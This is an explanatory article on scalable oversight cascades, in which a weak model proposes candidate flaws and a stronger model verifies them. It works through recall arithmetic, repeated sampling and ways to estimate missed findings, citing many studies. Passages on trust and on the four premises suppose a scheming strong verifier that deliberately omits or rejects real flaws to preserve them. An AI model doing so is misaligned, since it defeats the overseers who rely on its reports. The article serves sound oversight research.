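# Weak proposers and strong verifiers in AI oversight, and the true findings that are never proposed

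## What it means for a weak model to propose and a strong model to verify

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. The meaning of the phrase has drifted over about ten years of use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight while training a model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The focus thus moved from a shortage of human time to a shortage of human ability, though anyone supervising a current model probably faces both.

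Either shortage pushes the supervisor towards using models to check models. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a language model to find which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of its records. A second model can reread the records for every training answer, which no lawyer could do. The supervisor then has to trust the second model, but the same paper notes that scalable oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model deserves trust. Much of the research therefore divides the work among several models, or between models and people, so that the result depends less on any one of them. These protocols are still mostly confined to research, and according to *Comprehension Audits* there is no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

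One way to divide oversight between two models is to have a weaker model, the proposer, search the material for candidate findings and a stronger model, the verifier, accept or reject each one. A finding is a specific claim that is either true or false, such as "this line contains this error". The two stages form a cascade because the verifier receives only what the proposer passes on. This arrangement can be called a "weak-to-strong verification cascade", though the term is not established and no founding paper appears to have introduced it.

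### A running example

Suppose a program consists of 10,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code), and 100 of them contain one flaw each. A weak model reads all 10,000 and flags 200, of which 40 are flawed and 160 are harmless. A strong model then examines those 200 and accepts 90% of the flawed functions and 5% of the harmless ones, which leaves 36 real flaws and 8 false alarms.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
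|---|---|---|
| Proposal recall | share of all true findings that the proposer puts forward | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Precision of the proposals | share of the proposer's candidates that are true | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| Verifier sensitivity | share of true candidates that the verifier accepts | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| False acceptance rate | share of false candidates that the verifier accepts | 8 of 160, or 5% |
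| End-to-end recall | share of all true findings that survive every stage | 36 of 100, or 36% |
| Precision of the result | share of accepted candidates that are true | 36 of 44, or about 82% |

The advantage of adding a verifier is higher precision. A programmer would waste four out of five inspections working from the weak model's list, but fewer than one in five working from the verified list. Recall falls from 40% to 36%. It could not have risen, because end-to-end recall is proposal recall multiplied by verifier sensitivity, which cannot exceed 100%. Of the 64 flaws missing from the verified list, the verifier wrongly rejected 4, and the weak model never proposed the other 60. A perfect verifier would return 40 real flaws and no false alarms, but it would still miss those 60.

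The programmer would also struggle to notice this. They can work out the precision by inspecting the 44 accepted candidates, but the recall depends on the total number of true findings, which is 100 in this invented example and unknown in practice.

### Stronger than what?

The proposer and the verifier can each be weak or strong, which allows four arrangements. A weak model can propose to another weak model, which is cheap. A strong model can propose to another strong model, which is expensive and makes sense if budget is not a constraint and the strong models are trusted. A strong model can also propose to a weak verifier. Most of the scalable oversight literature studies this third arrangement, because the weak verifier stands in for a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, describes debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker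 judge, and consultancy, in which one model argues alone. The fourth arrangement is the cascade, in which a weak model proposes and a strong one verifies.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring all four. It tests 15 language models as both generators and verifiers, pairing every generator with every verifier on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning that have known answers. Errors from weak models were easier to catch. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models tended to contain contradictions, whereas those from strong models carried an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument.

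A second result also favours the cascade. On 181 mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70 to 80% of the time on average, the small Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o had filtered both models' attempts, the gap was 2.5 points. Over whole datasets, the gap usually narrowed by less, 30 to 50%. The models are old and mostly small, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. Zhou and colleagues also measured precision, the share of correct solutions among those the verifier kept. That is sensible for 64 attempts at a problem with one answer, but in a search for 100 separate things, precision could be excellent even if 60 of them were never found.

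All four arrangements compare the proposer with the verifier. The comparison between the overseers and the system they oversee also matters, and the two are easy to confuse because both use the words weak and strong. Suppose a laboratory's newest model wrote the 10,000 functions, a small model proposes, and last year's best model verifies. The verifier is stronger than the proposer but weaker than the model that wrote the code. This is scalable oversight in the sense of *Confirmation bias* (2025), where a weaker system has to supervise a stronger one reliably. If a small model had written the functions instead, the same two overseers would be doing ordinary quality control. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the overseen model. That gap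 is different from the one between proposer and verifier, and a result about either does not carry over to the other.

Sandwiching is an experimental design that focuses on the overseer's side of this arrangement. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) observed that the language model GPT-3 had absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on a web forum, yet did not reliably give it. A sandwiching experiment uses a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result only at the end.

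Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, with existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words and where they had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Participants alone got 57% right on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY, the model's best results were 66% and 67%, and participants who could chat with the model reached 75% and 77%. Dividing proposing from verifying helped on the stories, where participants asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then checked it against the text. The paper lists several limitations. In each group of five, the researchers left out one participant who beat the model unaided. They also revealed the right answer after every question, and participants sometimes accepted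 false claims that the model made confidently. The result is still an early sign that an overseer who knows less than the model can get better answers with it than the model gives alone.

### Why let the weaker model search

The obvious objection to the cascade is that it puts the weaker model in the role where mistakes do the most damage. If the strong model judges code better, it could read all 10,000 functions itself.

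The usual reason is cost. If the strong model costs 20 times as much per function as the weak one, having it read everything costs as much as 200,000 weak readings. The cascade uses 10,000 weak readings and 200 strong ones, which together cost as much as 14,000 weak readings, or 7% of the price. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) treat a related trade-off formally in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. A cheap, noisy check scores each answer from a language model. The system rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores, and sends the rest to an expensive check such as a human inspection or a test run. On mathematical reasoning and sequential puzzles, they report reliability comparable to checking everything the expensive way, with far fewer expensive checks. Their cheap check can accept an answer without further review, which a proposer in a cascade cannot do. Their guarantee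 against wrong rejections also relies on sending a few randomly chosen low-scoring answers to the expensive check, a step the plain cascade in the example lacks.

Trust is a less obvious reason, but perhaps a more interesting one for AI safety. The most capable model may be the one its developers understand least. In a LessWrong post about supervising models more capable than their overseers, Ansh proposes testing oversight methods under the assumption that the most capable models are scheming, that is, deliberately working against the people evaluating them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing safety research over to AI systems entirely, and argues that this is safest with systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Neither source is about cascades, but the reasoning applies to them. If the strong model searched alone and deliberately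 left out a flaw, there would be no record of the omission. In the cascade, a less suspect model has written down 200 candidates, and a person can recheck some of the 156 that the strong model rejected.

The remaining reason is that a different model gives a separate look. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model can tell whether another's answers are right, and how this varies with the difference in capability between them. On MMLU the difference hardly mattered: a model of the same size from another family checked about as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts without a list of options, stronger verifiers did better. So a second model helps partly because it is different, and a weak model can be different too. But these results concern checking answers, not searching for errors, so they don't show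 whether a weak model would find flaws that a strong model would have missed.

### Four premises

The case for the cascade needs four things to be true together.

The weak model's list has to contain most of the true findings. This coverage premise is false in the running example, where the list has 40 of the 100. Meeting it can also reduce the cost savings. *WebOverlay* (2026) describes a system that detects overlays on web pages, and reports a test in which a cheap detector chose which of 2,364 pages the main model would see. When the cheap detector sent 46.7% of the pages to the main model, it kept only 69% of the true overlays. To keep 95%, it had to send 88.6% of the pages, which saved very little. The paper calls the result largely negative and attributes it to cheap detectors that rank pages poorly. A better first stage would improve this tradeoff, but any first stage faces some version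 of it, because a longer list misses fewer true findings but costs more to check.

The strong model has to be able to tell true candidates from false ones, which is the checking premise. This premise rests on the hope that verifying is easier than producing. That is true of some tasks, such as factorization, where multiplying two primes to confirm an answer is much easier than finding them. It is less clear for claims about flaws, because a verifier may need to understand much of the surrounding program before it can reject "this line contains this error". Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which makes the check about as hard as the original task. On hard problems, 39% of the correct solutions that verifiers wrongly rejected were rejected because of a mistake in the verifier's own working.

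The verifier's errors must also be independent of the proposer's. If they are, the two error rates multiply, according to *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language models used to probe computer systems for weaknesses. The proposer in the example flags 160 of the 9,900 sound functions, or 1.6%. If the verifier would wrongly accept 5% of sound functions in general, and its errors are independent, it accepts 5% of the 160, which is 8. But all 160 looked flawed to one language model, and the verifier may repeat its mistake. If it does so on half of them and judges the rest as before, 84 false alarms get through instead of 8, and precision drops from 82% to 30%. If it repeats the mistake every time, it filters out no false alarms. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently prompted models from one family tend to fail on the same inputs, and recommends a verifier from another provider,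 one that uses another kind of evidence, or a rule-based check.

Finally, the strong model has to report honestly what it sees. It could recognize a real flaw and reject it anyway, and a 90% sensitivity measured on test cases doesn't guarantee that it will report a flaw that a scheming model is trying to preserve. One reason to build a cascade and have the weak model search is that the strong model may not be trustworthy, but the strong model still makes the final decision. The list of rejected candidates reduces this problem if someone rechecks a few of them and can judge whether the flaws are real.

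### Weak-to-strong generalization is something else

A similar name belongs to a different idea. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, asked what happens when a weak model supplies the training labels for a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers, let it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison they trained the large model on correct answers too, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

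(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 75%, the fraction of the gap recovered is 0.5. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, they typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% once they added a term to the training objective that rewards confident predictions. The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

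Their explanation is that a large model already represents much of what the task needs, so weak labels only have to bring it out. As Ansh explains, scalable oversight tries to make the overseer stronger, while weak-to-strong generalization tries to make the student learn the right thing from an overseer who stays weak. The cascade belongs with scalable oversight, because it trains no model and uses the strong model's knowledge only to check the candidates it is given. If the weak model's verdicts on other code had been used as training labels, the strong model would then read all 10,000 functions itself and might well flag some of the 60 flaws that the weak model misses. In the cascade, the strong model never checks those flaws because the weak model doesn't propose them.

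Work since 2023 has tried to close the rest of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026), for instance, learns which weak labels to trust. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers on a pair of small Qwen models, had recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the best methods improved the production model Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which is within the noise.

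## How true findings are lost before verification

In the running example, end-to-end recall is proposal recall multiplied by verifier sensitivity, or 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The formula holds whether or not the two models make similar mistakes, as long as sensitivity is measured on the true candidates the strong model receives. Sensitivity measured on other flaws can give the wrong recall. Weak models probably find the obvious flaws, which are probably easier to confirm, so the 90% might not hold for the flaws a better proposer would add.

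Better proposing could raise end-to-end recall more than better checking, since even a perfect verifier would raise it only from 36% to 40%. If the weak model found 50 of the 100 flaws, recall would reach 45% with the same verifier. If it found 80, the strong model could wrongly reject half of them and recall would still be 40%. At the example's values, an additional percentage point of proposal recall adds 0.9 points to end-to-end recall, while an additional point of verifier sensitivity adds only 0.4.

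Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, proves the same kind of limit for recommendation systems in which a retrieval method that needs little compute selects perhaps 100 products from a catalogue and a language model ranks them. Wang concedes that the theorem is intuitive, and the measurements are more useful. Across eight datasets of products, films and news, the retrieval method found only 2 to 19% of the relevant items. On the three main datasets, all from Amazon, no language model from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters did significantly better than the retrieval method's own ranking. Poor retrieval only partly explains this. On the one dataset with enough retrieved items to tell, every reranker achieved less than 16% of what its candidates allowed, so the ranking was poor too. Predicting what someone will buy next is also a much noisier task than finding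 a flaw in a function.

### Why the loss leaves no trace

The 4 flaws that the strong model wrongly rejected are at least recorded among the rejected candidates. The 60 that the weak model never proposed are in the 9,800 functions it did not flag, about one in every 163, and nothing distinguishes those functions from the rest.

The programmer's list of accepted candidates would look the same whether the program had contained 40 flaws and the weak model had found them all, or 400 flaws and the model had found a tenth of them. End-to-end recall would be 90% in the first case and 9% in the second.

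Other fields have the same difficulty. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that a platform cannot measure the recall of its content moderation without finding violations among the posts it left up. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) describes a system that extracts false claims from social media posts during disasters. Human checkers confirmed that the extractions were highly accurate, but the researchers could not tell how many false claims the system had missed, because searching all the posts by hand would have cost too much. Estimating that number without a complete list of the false claims requires separate methods.

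Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested how well language models notice wrong and missing entries in answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. They either added a wrong entry to a key or removed a right one, and the models noticed the added entries six to seven times as often as the removed ones. In one comparison that subtracts false alarms on flawless keys, the detection rates were 0.30 for added entries and 0.09 for removed ones, and the second rate was not clearly different from zero. A reviewer can challenge an entry on the page, but has to work out the list again to notice a missing one. The verifier in a cascade only deletes entries, and Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of review pushes a list further towards omission.

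*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in medicine. Models read the transcript of a consultation and a clinical note that another system might have drafted from it. The notes came in pairs, one intact and one with a single error. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the intact one 79 to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so 50 to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically did not produce usable detection.

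The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. The more sensitive of two versions of this method flagged 37% of the notes that had an omission and 6% of the flawless ones. The method works by adding a proposer, so the model still can't check a fact it didn't list. The difficulty with omissions may be specific to models. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

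Benchmarks can also hide this loss. Some published evaluations of recommendation systems insert the right item into the candidate list before the language model ranks it. When Wang replaced those lists with the items the retrieval step actually returned, scores on the three Amazon datasets fell by 92 to 95%. A laboratory that tests its verifier on a collection of known flaws also supplies the true candidates itself. It learns that the verifier accepts 90% of them, but not that 60 flaws would never have become candidates.

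### Running the weak model again

The cheapest remedy for low coverage is to run the weak model several times and pool its candidates. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second pass may flag a flaw that the first one missed. Let p be the probability that a single pass detects a particular flaw. If the passes are independent for that flaw, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, and the expected coverage is

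coverage after k passes = average over all flaws of 1 − (1 − p)^k

The same expression, called pass@k, gives the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives it in that form.

The average must be taken over individual flaws because some are much easier to spot than others. Suppose that 60 of the 100 flaws have p = 0.6, another 20 have p = 0.2, and the last 20 have p = 0. One pass then finds 36 + 4 = 40 flaws, as in the running example. Ten passes find practically all of the 60 easy flaws and about 18 of the 20 harder ones, for a total of about 78. More passes cannot raise the total above 80. Someone who knew only that one pass finds 40% might assume p = 0.4 for every flaw and expect ten passes to find 99.

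The longer list also contains more false candidates. The table assumes that every pass adds 160 new ones and that the verifier still accepts 90% of true candidates and 5% of false ones.

| Passes | Flaws proposed | Prediction if p = 0.4 for every flaw | Flaws confirmed | False alarms accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| 2 | 58 | 64 | 52 | 16 | 76% |
| 5 | 73 | 92 | 66 | 40 | 62% |
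| 10 | 78 | 99 | 70 | 80 | 47% |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 72 | 160 | 31% |

Later passes find fewer and fewer new flaws but add false alarms at a constant rate. The second ten passes add 2 confirmed flaws and 80 false alarms. The assumption of 160 new false candidates per pass is pessimistic but not absurd. If the weak model's false candidates were spread randomly over the 9,900 sound functions, ten passes would flag about 1,490 different ones, and precision would be 48% instead of 47%. If the model flagged the same 160 functions every time, precision would be 90%. Most models probably fall somewhere in between.

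*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, proves the general results behind this arithmetic. Using the average p always overestimates coverage when flaws differ in difficulty and there is more than one pass, because many later detections are of easy flaws already on the list. As the number of passes grows, coverage approaches the share of flaws with p above zero.

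A finite number of passes cannot show exactly where that limit lies. If each of the last 20 flaws had a 0.001 chance of being found per pass instead of 0, the limit would be 100 instead of 80. Yet ten passes would find an average of only 0.2 of these 20 flaws, and finding half of them would take about 700 passes. The correlation between passes doesn't determine the limit either. The paper gives two cases with the same average detection rate of 10% and the same correlation of 0.1 between any two passes, but coverage approaches 100% in one and 53% in the other.

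All of this assumes that each pass repeats the same procedure. A different prompt, more context or another model can change p, even for flaws where it was zero. Varying the passes may therefore help more than adding more of them, but only if the variants find different flaws.

Experiments with repeated sampling show that later gains can be slow. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how many benchmark problems a model solves at least once as the number of attempts grows, and found that an exponentiated power law describes most of the curves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the power law by how success rates vary across problems. The chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over problems falls only as a power of that number if enough problems have a success rate close to zero.

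If every flaw had the same p, halving the number of missed flaws would always take the same number of additional passes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that if the missed share instead follows a power law, shrinking as k^(−α) after k passes, each halving multiplies the number of passes by 2^(1/α). With α = 0.5, each halving takes four times as many passes, so reducing the missed share from 40% to 10% would take 16 times as many. This calculation excludes flaws that the model can never find.

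### When the strong model should search itself

If repeated weak searches reach a ceiling, why not have the strong model search instead? Counting a weak reading as 1 unit of compute and a strong reading or check as 20, as before, the cascade uses 14,000 units to confirm 36 flaws.

Suppose the strong model notices 70% of flaws when it reads a function without a hint. As a verifier it accepts 90% of the real flaws proposed to it, and we assume this rate is higher because a specific claim helps it look in the right place. With 14,000 units it can read 700 functions, which contain about 7 flaws, and find 5 of them. With 200,000 units it can read all 10,000 functions and find 70 flaws.

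So the cascade pays about 390 units per flaw and a full strong search about 2,860. More generally, the cascade finds more flaws per unit of cost whenever

cascade recall ÷ strong-search recall > 1/c + m

where c is how many times more the strong model costs and m is the share of functions that the weak model flags. In the example the left side is 0.36 ÷ 0.70 = 0.51, and the right side is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. The inequality would hold even if the strong model cost only three times as much as the weak one. It becomes hard to satisfy when the weak model flags almost everything. For the cheap detector in *WebOverlay*, which had to forward 88.6% of the pages, the right side would be 0.94 at a price ratio of 20, which leaves practically no advantage.

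Using fewer units per flaw does not help someone who needs to find nearly all the flaws. Moving from the cascade to a full strong search finds 34 more flaws for an additional 186,000 units, or about 5,500 each. If leaving a flaw in the program is worse than spending that much, the strong search is worthwhile, even though the cascade is seven times as efficient. This could easily be true in security, where an attacker may need only one flaw.

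Repeating the weak search is often a better use of the first part of a larger budget. Ten weak passes use 100,000 units, and checking their 1,678 distinct candidates uses about 33,600 more. They confirm 70 flaws with two thirds of the units that the strong search uses. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives another example, in which a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts needs 29 attempts to reach a 95% chance of success on one task, and a model that succeeds on 2% needs 149. If the less successful model costs a tenth as much per attempt, it reaches the same chance for about half the money, but a model that never succeeds can't reach it however little each attempt costs.

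In the running example, another ten passes by the weak model would take about 132,000 units and find fewer than 2 additional flaws, or some 77,000 units per flaw. By then it is better to have the strong model read the roughly 8,300 functions it has not yet checked, which would take about 166,000 units. If it noticed 70% of the 22 flaws still hidden there, it would find about 15, at 11,000 units each. 70% may be too high, because flaws the weak model never finds may be hard for the strong model too, and the two may share blind spots. But even if the strong model noticed only a tenth of the hidden flaws, it would use about as many units per flaw as the additional weak passes.

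The cost comparison omits the strong model's own false alarms. Only 1% of the functions contain a flaw, so a model that flags even a small share of the sound functions produces mostly false alarms. If the strong model searched every function and wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, it would report 495 false alarms alongside the 70 real flaws, a precision of 12%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* calculates that precision at this base rate would be 48% even with 90% sensitivity and a false acceptance rate of only 1%. The cascade's precision is much higher mainly because the weak model's list raises the share of flawed functions from 1% to 20% before the strong model sees them. A full strong search would probably need its own checking stage.

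How the strong model searches also affects how many true findings it misses. Chen and colleagues gave models from the Qwen2.5 family a short list of words and a rule, such as having a double letter. The largest model scored 0.77 when it judged each word individually and 0.48 when it had to write out all the words that satisfied the rule. (The score, F1, combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) These models answered without reasoning first. When the newer GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, its gap on this kind of test almost disappeared. It is still safer to have the strong model read each function separately, as the example assumes, than to ask it for every flaw in the program at once, though reading them separately takes more compute.

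*VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used four specialized recognizers to read 263 images of chemical structures from journals, and accepted a reading when at least two agreed. It accepted a correct reading for 73% of the images. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 alone read 62% correctly, at an estimated cost of $5.13. Combining the two methods, with GPT-5.5 handling only the 48 images on which no two recognizers agreed, raised the total to 80% and reduced the estimated cost to $1.31.

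The specialized recognizers were therefore cheaper than the larger general model and better on most images, and the larger model was useful mainly where they failed. Disagreement among the recognizers showed which images needed the larger model. A search for flaws lacks this signal, because a function that the weak model hasn't flagged looks the same whether it is sound or contains a flaw that the model missed.

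### Whether a stricter verifier compensates for a weak proposer

In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tried to test directly whether stricter checks lead to better results when the proposer stays the same. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the main data. The proposer was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters that runs on a laptop. It proposed rules for scheduling jobs in a factory and, in a second domain, for handing computing tasks from vehicles to roadside units in a simulation built on Beijing taxi routes.

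Each domain had 100 matched pairs. For each pair, the model made 20 proposals and a random generator made another 20 as a control. Three verifier programs then each screened both sets. The weakest did minimal screening, the standard one enforced all the constraints, and the strictest added a stress test. From each set, each verifier promoted the surviving proposal with the best score on the training data, and the researchers scored it once on fresh data.

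The hypothesis was that the language model's advantage over random proposals would grow as the verifier became stricter, but it failed in both domains. In scheduling, the advantage did not differ significantly between the strictest and weakest verifiers. In the vehicle domain, it shrank from 0.102 with the weakest verifier to 0.062 with the strictest. The two weaker verifiers promoted the same proposal in all 100 scheduling pairs and 99 of the 100 vehicle pairs. In one vehicle pair, the stress test rejected a rule that would have scored 0.52 on fresh data, and the rule promoted in its place scored zero.

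The researchers also ran an analysis they had not preregistered, which examined the effect of pooling the language model's proposals with the random ones. In almost half the pairs, the best random proposal beat the language model's best. Pooling would have improved the scheduling result by 1.52 units on the study's scale, a statistically clear gain. In the vehicle domain, it would have brought no gain and might have done slight harm.

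These results are consistent with the proposals limiting the outcome, but they are weak evidence for it. The verifiers differed less in strength than their names suggest. The three vehicle verifiers rejected nearly the same share of a set of test rules (34.8%, 35.5% and 36.1%). The scheduling verifiers were further apart, but even the strictest rejected only 11%. The proposer was tiny and often did worse than random guessing, which is little evidence of how a capable model would perform. Combining the sets also doubled the number of candidates from 20 to 40, so the gain in scheduling might come from having more proposals rather than more varied ones.

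The task Chen, Zhang and Zhang studied also differs from oversight. They measured the quality of one chosen rule, whereas a cascade has to find as many separate flaws as possible. Their verifiers were programs that apply fixed tests, not stronger models that judge claims. They have preregistered a follow-up that deliberately varies the pool while holding the verifier fixed, which should show the pool's effect more clearly.

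### Pipelines whose first stage sets the limit

Better evidence comes from working systems in which researchers measured the first stage separately. In *VERDICT*, a program must cut each chemical structure out of the page before the recognizers can read it. Guan and colleagues ran the whole system on figures from chemistry articles and released 6,146 labelled structures. A chemist checked 400 of the labels and found 99.5% correct in the stricter of two groups and 95.8% in the other. The researchers tested the cutting stage on only 20 figures, where the program recovered 36 of 41 structures (88%, with an uncertainty range of 75 to 95%). A vision model, not a person, supplied the reference count of 41. The evidence that the labels are correct is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the collection is complete.

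Guan and colleagues deliberately accept too many cuttings. A cutting that shows no molecule does little harm because the recognizers rarely agree on a molecule for it, but nothing later in the system can restore a structure that the first program left out. The same approach works well in any cascade whose second stage is reliable and uses few resources. It has greater drawbacks in the running example, where each additional candidate takes 20 units to check and 5% of the false ones get through.

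Fact-checking has a similar first stage, because a system must extract a claim before it can look it up. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a system that extracts chemical facts from a language model's answer, compares them with databases, and gives the model the correct value whenever they don't match. The model corrected 80 to 97% of flagged errors, but the share of errors that the system flagged ranged from 19 to 94%, depending on the kind of fact.

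Their formula for the remaining errors contains the same kind of product as the recall formula:

remaining error rate = initial error rate × (1 − detection recall × repair success) + new errors from false flags

For molecular formulas, the initial error rate was 22%, detection recall was 0.82 and repair success was 0.97. Ignoring new errors, the formula predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, and the researchers observed 4%.

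The model Qwen3-235B gave the wrong formation energy for a compound in 59% of the cases where it committed to an answer. The system flagged none of the 57 errors it could have caught, so the model's answers did not significantly improve, although the repair stage worked well elsewhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 got about half of its molecular formulas wrong. Its answers did not improve either, because it wrote the numbers as subscript characters, which the extraction program could not read. A larger database or a better repair stage would not have helped with either problem.

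Polat and colleagues also tried to detect more errors by flagging values on which repeated answers disagreed. For formation energies, this raised detection from 19% to about 94% where the program could extract the values, but the final answers were no more accurate. The method also flagged many correct values, and it did not supply corrections. When the model regenerated flagged answers, only 46% were correct. Flagging more values therefore helped only as far as the next stage could use them.

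Some first stages lose few true findings. *QUACK* (2026) compares what language models say in a game of deception with a log of what happened, and a human check found that its extraction stage recovered 220 of 223 claims. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports written by AI systems, estimates that its checking process covers about 91% of the claims that need outside evidence. Such claims are stated in the text, so finding them mostly takes careful reading. A proposer that has to search a program for flaws has no such statements to read, so it will probably miss more.

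Better coverage also does not always improve the final result much. *PolarMem* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model proposes concepts that may appear in an image, and a later stage records which ones are present. When the model proposed 97% of the relevant concepts instead of 83%, the final score rose from 49.9 to 53.1. The system still could not recover a concept that the model had never proposed, but most of its remaining errors had other causes.

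## Estimating how many findings were missed

The programmer in the running example can estimate the weak model's proposal recall without a complete list of the flaws. They can plant flaws, test the model on previously reported ones, compare two proposers' findings, or audit a random sample of the functions the model didn't flag. Each method is biased, and most are likely to overestimate recall.

### Planted flaws

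Suppose the programmer puts one flaw in each of 50 sound functions and the weak model flags 30 of them. Its recall on planted flaws is 60%, with a 95% interval of 45 to 74%. If the 40 real flaws it found were also 60% of the total, the program would contain about 67. But its true recall on real flaws is 40%, which is outside the interval. The interval only covers chance variation in a sample of 50, not the possibility that planted flaws are easier to find than real ones.

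Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972, according to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues' 2001 study of the related overlap method described below, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find, because the defects programmers make naturally are difficult to imitate.

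Planted flaws can also differ in kind from real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a test of language models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts. The researchers planted one type of error by changing a 2.25-fold speed-up in the abstract or introduction to 2.5-fold and leaving the original figure in the results. They planted another by reversing a statement about the method but keeping the passages that supported the original. A reviewer can find such errors by comparing two parts of the text, but comparison would not reveal a badly designed experiment that the manuscript describes consistently.

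The mix of planted errors can largely determine the measured recall. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put errors in a table of facts from ten documents and then had a language model check it. The model found one of four passages of random text and one of ten wrong publication dates, but none of the 40 cells whose contents had been swapped between rows or columns. Its recall would have been 25% in a test with only random text and zero in a test with only swapped cells.

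Many of these tests are also small. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) cites an experiment by Liu and Shah, who put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found 7 of the errors. The survey presents this as a sign that the models can match human experts, but with 13 papers the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 25% to 81%.

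### Sets of known issues

The programmer can use real flaws that users and earlier reviewers have reported instead of artificial ones. The calculation of repeated passes used 60 easy flaws, which the weak model finds 60% of the time, and 20 harder ones, which it finds 20% of the time. If people have reported 45 of the easy flaws and 5 of the harder ones, the weak model finds an average of 28 of these 50, so its recall appears to be 56%.

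This estimate is too high because the set omits flaws that everyone has missed. If the flaws that the weak model can't find are also hard for people to find, few of them will ever enter the set. Adding more reports of easy flaws would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 40%. A program that scored the weak model against the set would also understate its precision, because it would count 12 of the 40 real flaws the model found as false alarms just because no one had reported them.

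A set of known defects improves as people use the material and run into its flaws. Two of the documents that Briand and colleagues studied were specifications for NASA satellite software, and their known defects were the ones found in later stages of development. Such a set is probably more complete than one reviewer's list, but it isn't available when the programmer has to decide whether to release the program.

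### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets with a mix of planted and natural errors for research on scalable oversight. Each contains long solutions or arguments, and experts recorded where the error is or what is wrong for most of the flawed ones.

The errors come from different sources. For one dataset, GPT-4 put errors into step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics and related subjects, and the researchers checked and revised the results. For GPQA Diamond Plus, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts, most of them with doctorates, tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. Adversarial MedQA uses mistakes that GPT-4 made on its own when answering medical exam questions. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed GPT-4's reasoning,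 spending a median of 29 minutes per question. In the CELS datasets, at least two experts reviewed every sentence of model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The fifth dataset, Python650, contains competition programs, half of which have a bug.

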